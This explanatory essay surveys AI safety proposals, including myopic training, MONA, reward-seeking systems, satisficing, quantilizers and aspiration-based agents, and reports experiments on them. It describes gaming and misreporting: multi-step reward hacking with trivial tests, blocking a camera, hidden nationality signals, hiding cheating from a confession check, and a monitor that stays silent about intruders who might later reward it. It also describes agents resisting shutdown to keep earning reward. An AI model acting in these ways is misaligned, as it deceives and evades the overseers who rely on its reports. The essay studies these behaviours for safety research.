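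Episode-limited myopia is less fragile, because an agent that adds up reward over a whole episode isn't affected by how the designer spreads the reward within it. But it still matters where the episode ends. If the second step of action B falls in a new episode, the agent takes A. Carlsmith distinguishes the unit developers call an episode from the period over which training pushes a model to care about consequences, and the two can differ. For example, training a language model to predict the next token also rewards it for computation that helps with later tokens, so calling each token an episode wouldn't mean that training never pushes the model to look further ahead.

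*Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. Shah's reward for following a fixed rule is an example, and an agent can maximise it without looking past the current step. A system that spends nine steps winning an operator's trust and abuses it at the tenth would count as myopic. Calling a system myopic therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour until someone specifies the reward.

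The post suggests that dangerous myopic goals are unlikely to arise in practice. A goal such as doing well at training seems more complicated than most objectives developers would train for, and there may be no way for training to reach it through steps that each improve performance. This prediction about training is plausible, but myopia itself is no reason to believe it.

### A button that a myopic agent should press

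Even with the rewards fixed, a myopic agent might act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the example of a button that adds 1 to the reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. Pressing always adds 1 to the current episode's reward, whatever happened in the previous one, so a myopic agent should press. But an agent that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 in every episode after the first, while one that never presses gets 0, so a far-sighted agent refuses. Refusing has the same structure as deception, since it gives up reward now for a better result later. The aim is therefore to build an agent that reliably presses.

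The agent might refuse because it expects similar agents to make the same choice. This reasoning is called superrationality. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets −9. If it refuses, its predecessor probably refused, and it gets 0. Refusing therefore looks better, even though the agent gives no weight to the next episode and can't change the last one.

Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect. Suppose a press instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to already being past that step expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refuses if p is above 10%. A system that can't tell whether it is in training or in deployment could behave deceptively for the same reason.

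Another version has two buttons. STOP gives the agent 1 and ends the environment, while DEFERENCE takes 1 from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. STOP looks better to an agent that is sure it exists. But if the agent suspects that it is only a simulation, run by its past self to decide whether to let it exist, it has a reason to choose DEFERENCE. An agent whose goal is not to press the first button will refuse to press it, however myopic it is.

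Apart from that last case, these agents care only about their own current reward. They refuse because of their beliefs about their situation or because they treat their choice as evidence about other agents. The post proposes a "dumb decision theory" for an agent that always defects against its copies, never doubts which agent it is and never turns itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, fits much of this description. But causal agents often do worse than other kinds, which gives them a reason to modify themselves. This should be less of a problem for a time-limited agent, because most of the benefits of modifying itself would come later.

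### Training that crosses episodes

The learning algorithm can also reward unintended foresight. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

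Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agents had a discount factor of 0 and couldn't see their previous action, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient algorithm almost always did. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that such algorithms reinforce whatever worked in the agent's situation, but not the earlier behaviour that led to that situation.

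The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of the agents then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The training ranked learners only by their latest reward, but this still favored cooperators. A learner that usually cooperates tends to have cooperated at the previous step, so it scores about 0, while a habitual defector scores about −0.5.

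Q-learning failed even without population-based training. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, despite a discount factor of 0. Q-learning records the average reward for each action, and this agent usually repeated its last action, so each average came mostly from steps that followed the same action. This made defecting look worse than it was. Adding the previous action to the state would correct the comparison, because defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows of the table, but it wouldn't stop population-based training from copying the cooperators.

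Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the plain algorithm's level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent replacement.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more drift only above 60% accuracy. The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase this kind of influence, but it doesn't measure how much influence real services have.

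### Rewards that arrive years later

The reward for an action doesn't have to arrive soon after it. In February 2026, Mallen of Redwood Research posted *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, about AI systems that want reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) summarises the argument: whoever ends up in power could reward past actions that helped them, using few resources. A system that wants only the reward for its current action might then take sides over who will be in power later.

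Suppose developers give a monitoring system 1 unit of reward for reporting a break-in. The system thinks the intruders have a 5% chance of eventually taking control, and that they would then give it 100 units for having kept quiet. Silence is worth 5 units on average, so the system stays silent. It is myopic in that it considers only the reward for its current action, but it counts that reward fully however late it arrives. Discounting by calendar time would remove this incentive, but discounting by task steps might not. Redwood Research calls this kind of influence plausible but quite uncertain, and suggests training systems to respond only to incentives that their developers control.

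Risk also depends on the scope of the reward a system seeks. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a system that seeks the best return on a single action may be as useful as one that seeks reward over a whole episode, but less likely to attempt a takeover. A system that wants reward for every copy of itself, in all episodes, is the most worrying. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) argues that training discourages this wider goal only if episodes affect one another.

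For example, developers might train a model to confess in a separate episode to any cheating in the main one. A model that cares about all episodes might hide the cheating so that it can continue, and would then lose the reward for confessing. Without such links between episodes, the wider goal could survive training unnoticed. For reward-seeking systems in the near future, the post gives a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they care about more and strategically hide it, and 20% that they care about more and don't hide it. These are tentative judgements that no experiment has measured.

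It is also unclear how often training produces reward-seekers of any kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a test that teaches a model what its grader and some other authority each prefer, then checks whose preferences it follows after different amounts of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

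### How MONA works

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, accepts that a purely short-sighted agent would be of little use for long tasks and gets its foresight from an overseer. In the version by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. If the overseer foresees that action B will earn 3 at the next step, it gives B an approval of 3, and the agent prefers B to action A, which earns 1 immediately. If the overseer can't foresee B's later reward, the agent takes A.

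MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through two or more undesired steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of what influences what to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about its current action.

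In the main MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The tests scored up to 1 for being valid and correct, regardless of how well they covered the problem, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 1, but the program passes all of the trivial tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. The total reward is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with trivial tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with thorough ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of tests receive 0.1 at the first step, and the program's reward at the second step doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests.

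Across ten training runs with each method, the ordinary model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so even a worthless program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had lower measured reward but wrote better programs, although both models received the same feedback at each step. The experiment is somewhat artificial, since the prompt described the model as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

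The gridworld test has longer runs. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. Delivering one box in 10 steps earns 0.9, while pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole, in 30 steps total, earns 1.7. When approval was calculated from the intended behaviour, the MONA agent delivered one box and stopped. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

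Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. A fully myopic agent then did the right thing less consistently, and finishing the task required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to discover the trick.

But looking further ahead doesn't always increase the total. In another example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

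### The choice of steps is part of the method

A designer could undo MONA's protection without changing any total reward. If the designer moved the program's expected score into the first step, trivial tests would immediately earn more than thorough ones, and the MONA agent would write them. Treating both steps as one would have the same effect. How the reward is split between steps matters as much here as it did for actions A and B, but now the designer has a reason to choose a particular split. The reward for a step should reflect what the overseer thinks of that step and should not depend on the result it eventually leads to.

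A test with loan applications shows that MONA can fail when results influence approval. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, such as by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model decided about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. But when a fixed copy of the model finished each case and approval depended on the copy's decision, the MONA model also learned to convey nationality through tone.

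Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. MONA does not prevent cheating within a step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the stored answers. Very capable systems might do unacceptable damage in one short step, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be to prevent this.

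MONA can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the myopic agent's policy is the best possible if approval equals the value of acting perfectly afterwards. Hudson's method for making agents accept new goals relies on the same kind of long-term prediction. If approval instead equals the value of letting a human expert take over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, an overseer wouldn't have approved AlphaGo's move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for stronger ones.

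### Can approval depend on the past?

Approval can depend on the past more easily than most rewards can. Farquhar and colleagues write approval as a function of the current state and action, but an overseer who remembers the whole history can base approval on all of it. This doesn't make planning harder, because the agent never has to predict future approvals or add them up.

The proof about perfect approval extends to any utility over finite histories. The approval for an action is then the highest expected utility of the complete history that the agent can still achieve after taking it, with no separate term for the immediate reward. An agent that takes the action with the highest approval at every step follows the best policy. For the diner who likes variety, fish and pasta both have an approval of 3 on the first day. After fish, pasta has an approval of 3 and fish has 1. The approvals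 for the best menu add up to 6, although the menu is worth 3. This does no harm because the method never uses their sum.

MONA also requires fewer comparisons than a utility function. The overseer only has to compare actions available after the same history, not histories with different pasts. But the overseer must still give each of those actions a number, so one who can't compare a career in music with one in law has no way to express that.

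Without a sum of rewards to link the agent's actions over time, the overseer has to remember what matters and apply the same standard throughout. Suppose the overseer approves a promise on Monday because it will secure someone's help, expecting the agent to pay on Friday. If a colleague who doesn't know about the promise takes over on Friday and approves of keeping the money, the agent keeps it. Harm can also build up gradually. An overseer who looks at one request at a time might approve each unit of solvent that a factory robot wants to dump, until the total is enough to kill the fish.

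Overseers could get help with prediction, but it matters what the helpers predict. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, leading the overseer to approve the trick that MONA should prevent. Redwood Research describes a way to get long-range forecasts from systems that care only about the short term. Each forecast is rewarded for matching a slightly later one, and the chain ends when the actual outcome is known. Because the system is rewarded now for a distant result, it also has a reason now to game how people measure that result.

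An overseer's good judgment can even weaken the original argument against deception. Carlsmith considers an overseer who rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profit. If the overseer judges well enough, the model that earns the most approval may be one that wants long-term profit. Although its training would be myopic at every step, that model would have a reason to care what happens to it afterwards.

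## What changes when the agent aims for enough instead of the most?

A satisficing agent, which aims for enough instead of the most, has no reason to continue once it reaches that amount, but only if the limit applies to the whole run. If the limit applies to each step, every later step gives the agent another reason to keep running. The effect of satisficing therefore depends on how the designer divides time, as does the effect of myopia, which restricts how far ahead an agent looks.

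The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't examine every option. A person selling a house might settle on a price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level, and expected people to raise it when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are scarce. AI safety researchers instead want to use the idea to give an agent no reason to look for an extreme plan, even though it could find one.

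### Three kinds of limit

Suppose an agent works for five days, earns rₜ on day t, and 10 units in total is enough. A designer could express this as:

- a daily cap, Σ min(rₜ, 2)
- a total cap, min(Σrₜ, 10)
- a threshold rule, which accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 10

| Earnings over five days | Plain sum | Daily cap | Total cap | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | Accepts |
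| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Accepts |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | Accepts |
| 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | Rejects |

With the daily cap, an agent that earns 10 on the first day gets credit for only 2. It can gain 8 more by running for the other four days, which it would lose if it were shut down that evening. The utility is still a sum of Markov rewards, and it depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the designer splits each day into a morning and an afternoon with a cap of 1 each, 2 units earned in one morning count as 1.

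With the total cap, the same agent reaches the cap on the first day, and shutdown after that doesn't reduce its utility. How the designer divides the days makes no difference. The utility is no longer separable over time, but adding the running total S to the state makes it a sum of rewards again, where earning r gives a reward of min(S + r, 10) − min(S, 10).

The threshold rule separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones but doesn't choose among the acceptable plans. If the agent can't lose the 10 units it earned on the first day, then stopping, continuing to work and resisting shutdown are all acceptable, and the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

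A softer limit makes each further unit worth less than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that AI companies should consider training systems to value resources this way, partly because people could then pay a misaligned system modest sums to cooperate. Here too, the utility function can apply to the total over time or to each payment separately. With a square-root utility, a hundred payments of $1 are worth 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. In the second case, the agent has a strong reason to stay running and collect small sums.

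### Do satisficers become maximisers?

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes the best-known objection to threshold rules. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan. This may be easier for a system that can rewrite its own code.

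This argument shows that a threshold rule allows the agent to become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title's. A commenter, BruceyB, supplied a case where the rule requires it. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she knows she will accept the 9, so she expects 8.5 and falls short. As a maximiser, she would hold out for 10 and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the show.

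Sally's problem comes from applying the threshold again after the toss. If she chose a whole plan at the start and kept to it, "refuse the 9 and take the 10" would meet the threshold without any rewriting. To keep to that plan after winning, she has to take into account that she might have lost the toss, as Machina's mother does when she hands over the treat. She also does what a maximiser would do, because only the best plan reaches 9. In easier cases many plans would meet the threshold, and she would be free to choose a modest one.

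The objection doesn't affect an agent with a total cap of 9. Ten paperclips count as 9, so Sally expects 8.5 whether she rewrites herself or not. But a capped agent is already a maximiser, and it maximises something close to the probability of reaching the cap. In Armstrong's example, an agent is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips. It is content if it has a threshold of 9, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. If its utility is instead capped at 9, its expected utility is only 8.1, so it may count its paperclips obsessively.

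Surplus resources make this worse. An agent that values no more than 9 paperclips, and has probably built 100, would give up 91 of them to become slightly more certain of having the other 9. An ordinary maximiser would refuse. A loss of resources that might deter a maximiser from resisting shutdown may therefore not deter a capped agent with plenty to spare. The daily cap has the same problem on each day separately.

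Applying a threshold to the expected total avoids the obsession with certainty but allows absurd gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes a threshold of 9, while a capped agent values it at almost nothing. Another commenter raised a danger that applies to both caps and to the threshold rule. The agent might build a separate machine that gathers resources without limit, and that machine might keep going after the agent has enough.

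### Sampling from plans that people trust

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented in 2016, is a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. The designer supplies a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a human might carry out. The agent ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, which is the top 10% if q is 0.1.

No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution D. For any cost c that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost therefore satisfies

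E_Q[c] = ΣQ(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q)ΣD(a)c(a)

where Q(a) and D(a) are the probabilities of plan a. Suppose one trusted plan in 1,000 ends in a disaster that costs 1,000, so the trusted cost is 1 on average. A maximiser picks the disastrous plan every time if it happens to score highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it at most once in 100 times, for an expected cost of at most 10. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is.

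*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, uses this bound to address the worry that an agent will build a maximiser. If people rarely delegate to maximisers, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, however well that would serve its goal. For example, if one trusted plan in a million builds a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will build one at most one time in 10,000.

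### One draw or ten?

The bound doesn't require additive preferences. If the agent samples a plan for the whole run, c can be any non-negative cost over histories, including one for breaking an old promise. The utility that ranks the plans can also depend on the whole history. Carey (2019) treats multi-step tasks this way in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, with policies as the options and scores for whole episodes.

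The protection shrinks quickly if the agent samples each step separately. Each step can make a given action 1/q times as likely, so a given sequence of T actions can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. With q = 0.1 and T = 10, the factor is 10¹⁰, compared with 10 if the agent samples the whole sequence at once.

Suppose a run consists of entering ten digits, the trusted distribution picks each digit at random, and one of the 10¹⁰ possible codes does 10¹⁰ units of damage. The expected damage under the trusted distribution is then 1. An agent that samples a whole code from the top tenth has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of entering the harmful one, so its expected damage is at most 10. An agent that samples from the top tenth of digits at each step always enters the highest-scoring one. If those digits form the harmful code, the agent is certain to do the full 10¹⁰ units of damage.

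Separate sampling is safe if the harm is a sum of costs that each depend on only one step's action. Each cost then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. Writing the harm as a sum of Markov costs isn't enough, because earlier choices must also have no effect on how much harm later ones do. For example, if the state records the earlier digits, the designer could assign all the damage from the harmful code to the last digit, and the factor would still be 10¹⁰.

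Separate sampling performs much better, which gives designers a reason to want it. Suppose each of ten steps has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the trusted distribution, for an average total of 5. Sampling each step from its top tenth raises the average total to 9.5, while sampling whole plans from the top tenth raises it to about 6.6. Sampling each step from its top 79% would keep the factor of 10, since (1/0.79)¹⁰ is about 10, but the average total would fall to about 6.0. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

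One compromise uses additivity directly. The designer limits how often the agent may visit each state, for example to ten times as often as the trusted policy does. Any harm that adds up over states is then at most ten times what the trusted policy would cause, however the agent chooses its actions. This limit only works if the state includes whatever makes an action harmful. Suppose a trusted person promises on half of all Mondays to pay someone that Friday, pays after each promise, and keeps the money in the other weeks. An agent could make promises equally often but pay only in the weeks without one. If Friday's state doesn't record the promise, the agent visits every state as often as the trusted person did, even though it breaks every promise and the trusted person broke none.

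### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The bound also assumes that effects missing from the utility function can only be harmful, and Carey examines what happens when some are beneficial. Suppose half of the trusted plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only plans from the harmful half and lose 100 every time. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives a guarantee. If the hidden harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either copying or maximising gives the best guarantee.

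Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) suggests that the unlimited case is the right model for a fully general autonomous system, because its actions can have complex effects far into the future. This is a serious restriction, since people most want a guarantee for general systems. Quantilizers may be better suited to narrower tasks.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score given to the agent differed from the real aim. The quantilizers imitated the recorded human runs with the highest given scores. In all three tasks, the maximiser got a high given score but did badly at the real aim. In the hopping task, for example, the robot was scored for leaning forward when the aim was to keep moving, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser at the real aim, but only the strictest one in the hopping task, with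 q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Lack of data may partly explain the pinball result, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded games is only about four games.

### Passing a target from step to step

An aspiration-based agent tries to hit a target instead of choosing the highest-ranked option. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of one variable equal a given number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several measures at once. The designer specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each, and the algorithm guarantees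 expected totals in that set whenever possible.

The agent starts with a target for the whole run and sets a new one after each step. Suppose its target is an expected total of 10 over two days. The first day yields 2 or 6 with equal probability, and the second can yield any amount from 0 to 12. The first day yields 4 on average, so the second has to average 6. The basic method sets the new target at the same relative position in the possible range, here the middle, so the agent aims for 6 after either result.

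The total is then either 8 or 12. Aiming for 8 after the bad day and 4 after the good one would bring the total to 10 every time. Dima and colleagues suggest reduced variance as an extra criterion for choosing actions. Without it, a target for the expected total can produce strange plans. For example, an agent that has earned 4 and has an even chance of being shut down overnight can meet its target of 10 by planning to earn 12 if it survives.

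The algorithm sets each new target by subtracting what the agent has already received, which makes sense only if the total is a sum. It also uses a form of the Bellman equation to calculate which totals are still possible from each state. A goal about the worst moment of a history doesn't fit, because there is nothing to subtract after a bad moment.

History augmentation can repair this. Dima and colleagues allow every step except the last to score zero, so only the final state counts. The designer can then ask for at least a 95% chance that the tea is ready and at most a 1% chance that the vase is broken. If a goal depends on the path, the final state has to record the relevant facts about it. Their method already assumes that no state recurs, so recording the full history wouldn't violate its assumptions, though it would make the calculation much larger.

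Unlike most of the earlier methods, this method doesn't have to compare every pair of histories. It doesn't combine the measures into a single number or rank results within the acceptable set. That suits a designer with incomplete preferences, but the goal is no longer an expected utility. For example, if the target is an expected total of 10, guaranteed totals of 0 and 20 both miss it, while a fair coin flip between them meets it. No expected utility function can rank the coin flip above both guaranteed totals.

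Many policies usually meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them for safety. It might stay close to what people normally do, or avoid situations from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that could bring back the extreme behaviour they are trying to avoid. They suggest that the agent choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely.

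### Can language models stop at enough?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a set point, as a body regulates its temperature. They ran each task ten times, for 100 steps each time, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. At every step, the prompt gave the current level, the latest reward and the full record of earlier steps. Eating raised the level, and random changes moved it up or down, so the model sometimes had to eat nothing.

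Both models mostly succeeded with one set point. With two independent set points of 100, some runs started well and then failed badly. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about ten units of the target for roughly 40 steps, then began to overconsume on one and finished 227 above its target. In another, it raised its consumption in increments of five until it was consuming 325 units at a time, and finished 10,978 above the target.

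In another task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced the goals at first but put everything into one of them from step 11 onward, ending with 1,076 units for that goal and 154 for the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with 125 units for one goal and 1,105 for the other.

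A faulty reward can't explain these failures, because the models lost reward by overeating and the running totals in the prompt contained all the history needed to calculate diminishing returns. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may revert to maximising, perhaps because their training added up different rewards, or that they may continue the pattern of their own recent actions. Consumption that rises by exactly five at a time looks more like the second explanation. Rerunning the tasks with only the current levels in the prompt would help to distinguish the two. The paper shows selected failures and gives no overall failure rate, so it doesn't establish how common they were.

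*SimulCost* (2026) found a similar problem in more practical work, where language models choose settings for physics simulations and every attempt uses more compute. Some models reached an acceptable result early and kept searching for the best one, although their instructions warned them about this. The models were also less efficient on tasks that allowed a wider range of answers than on tasks that required high accuracy, even though the less strict tasks should have needed less compute.
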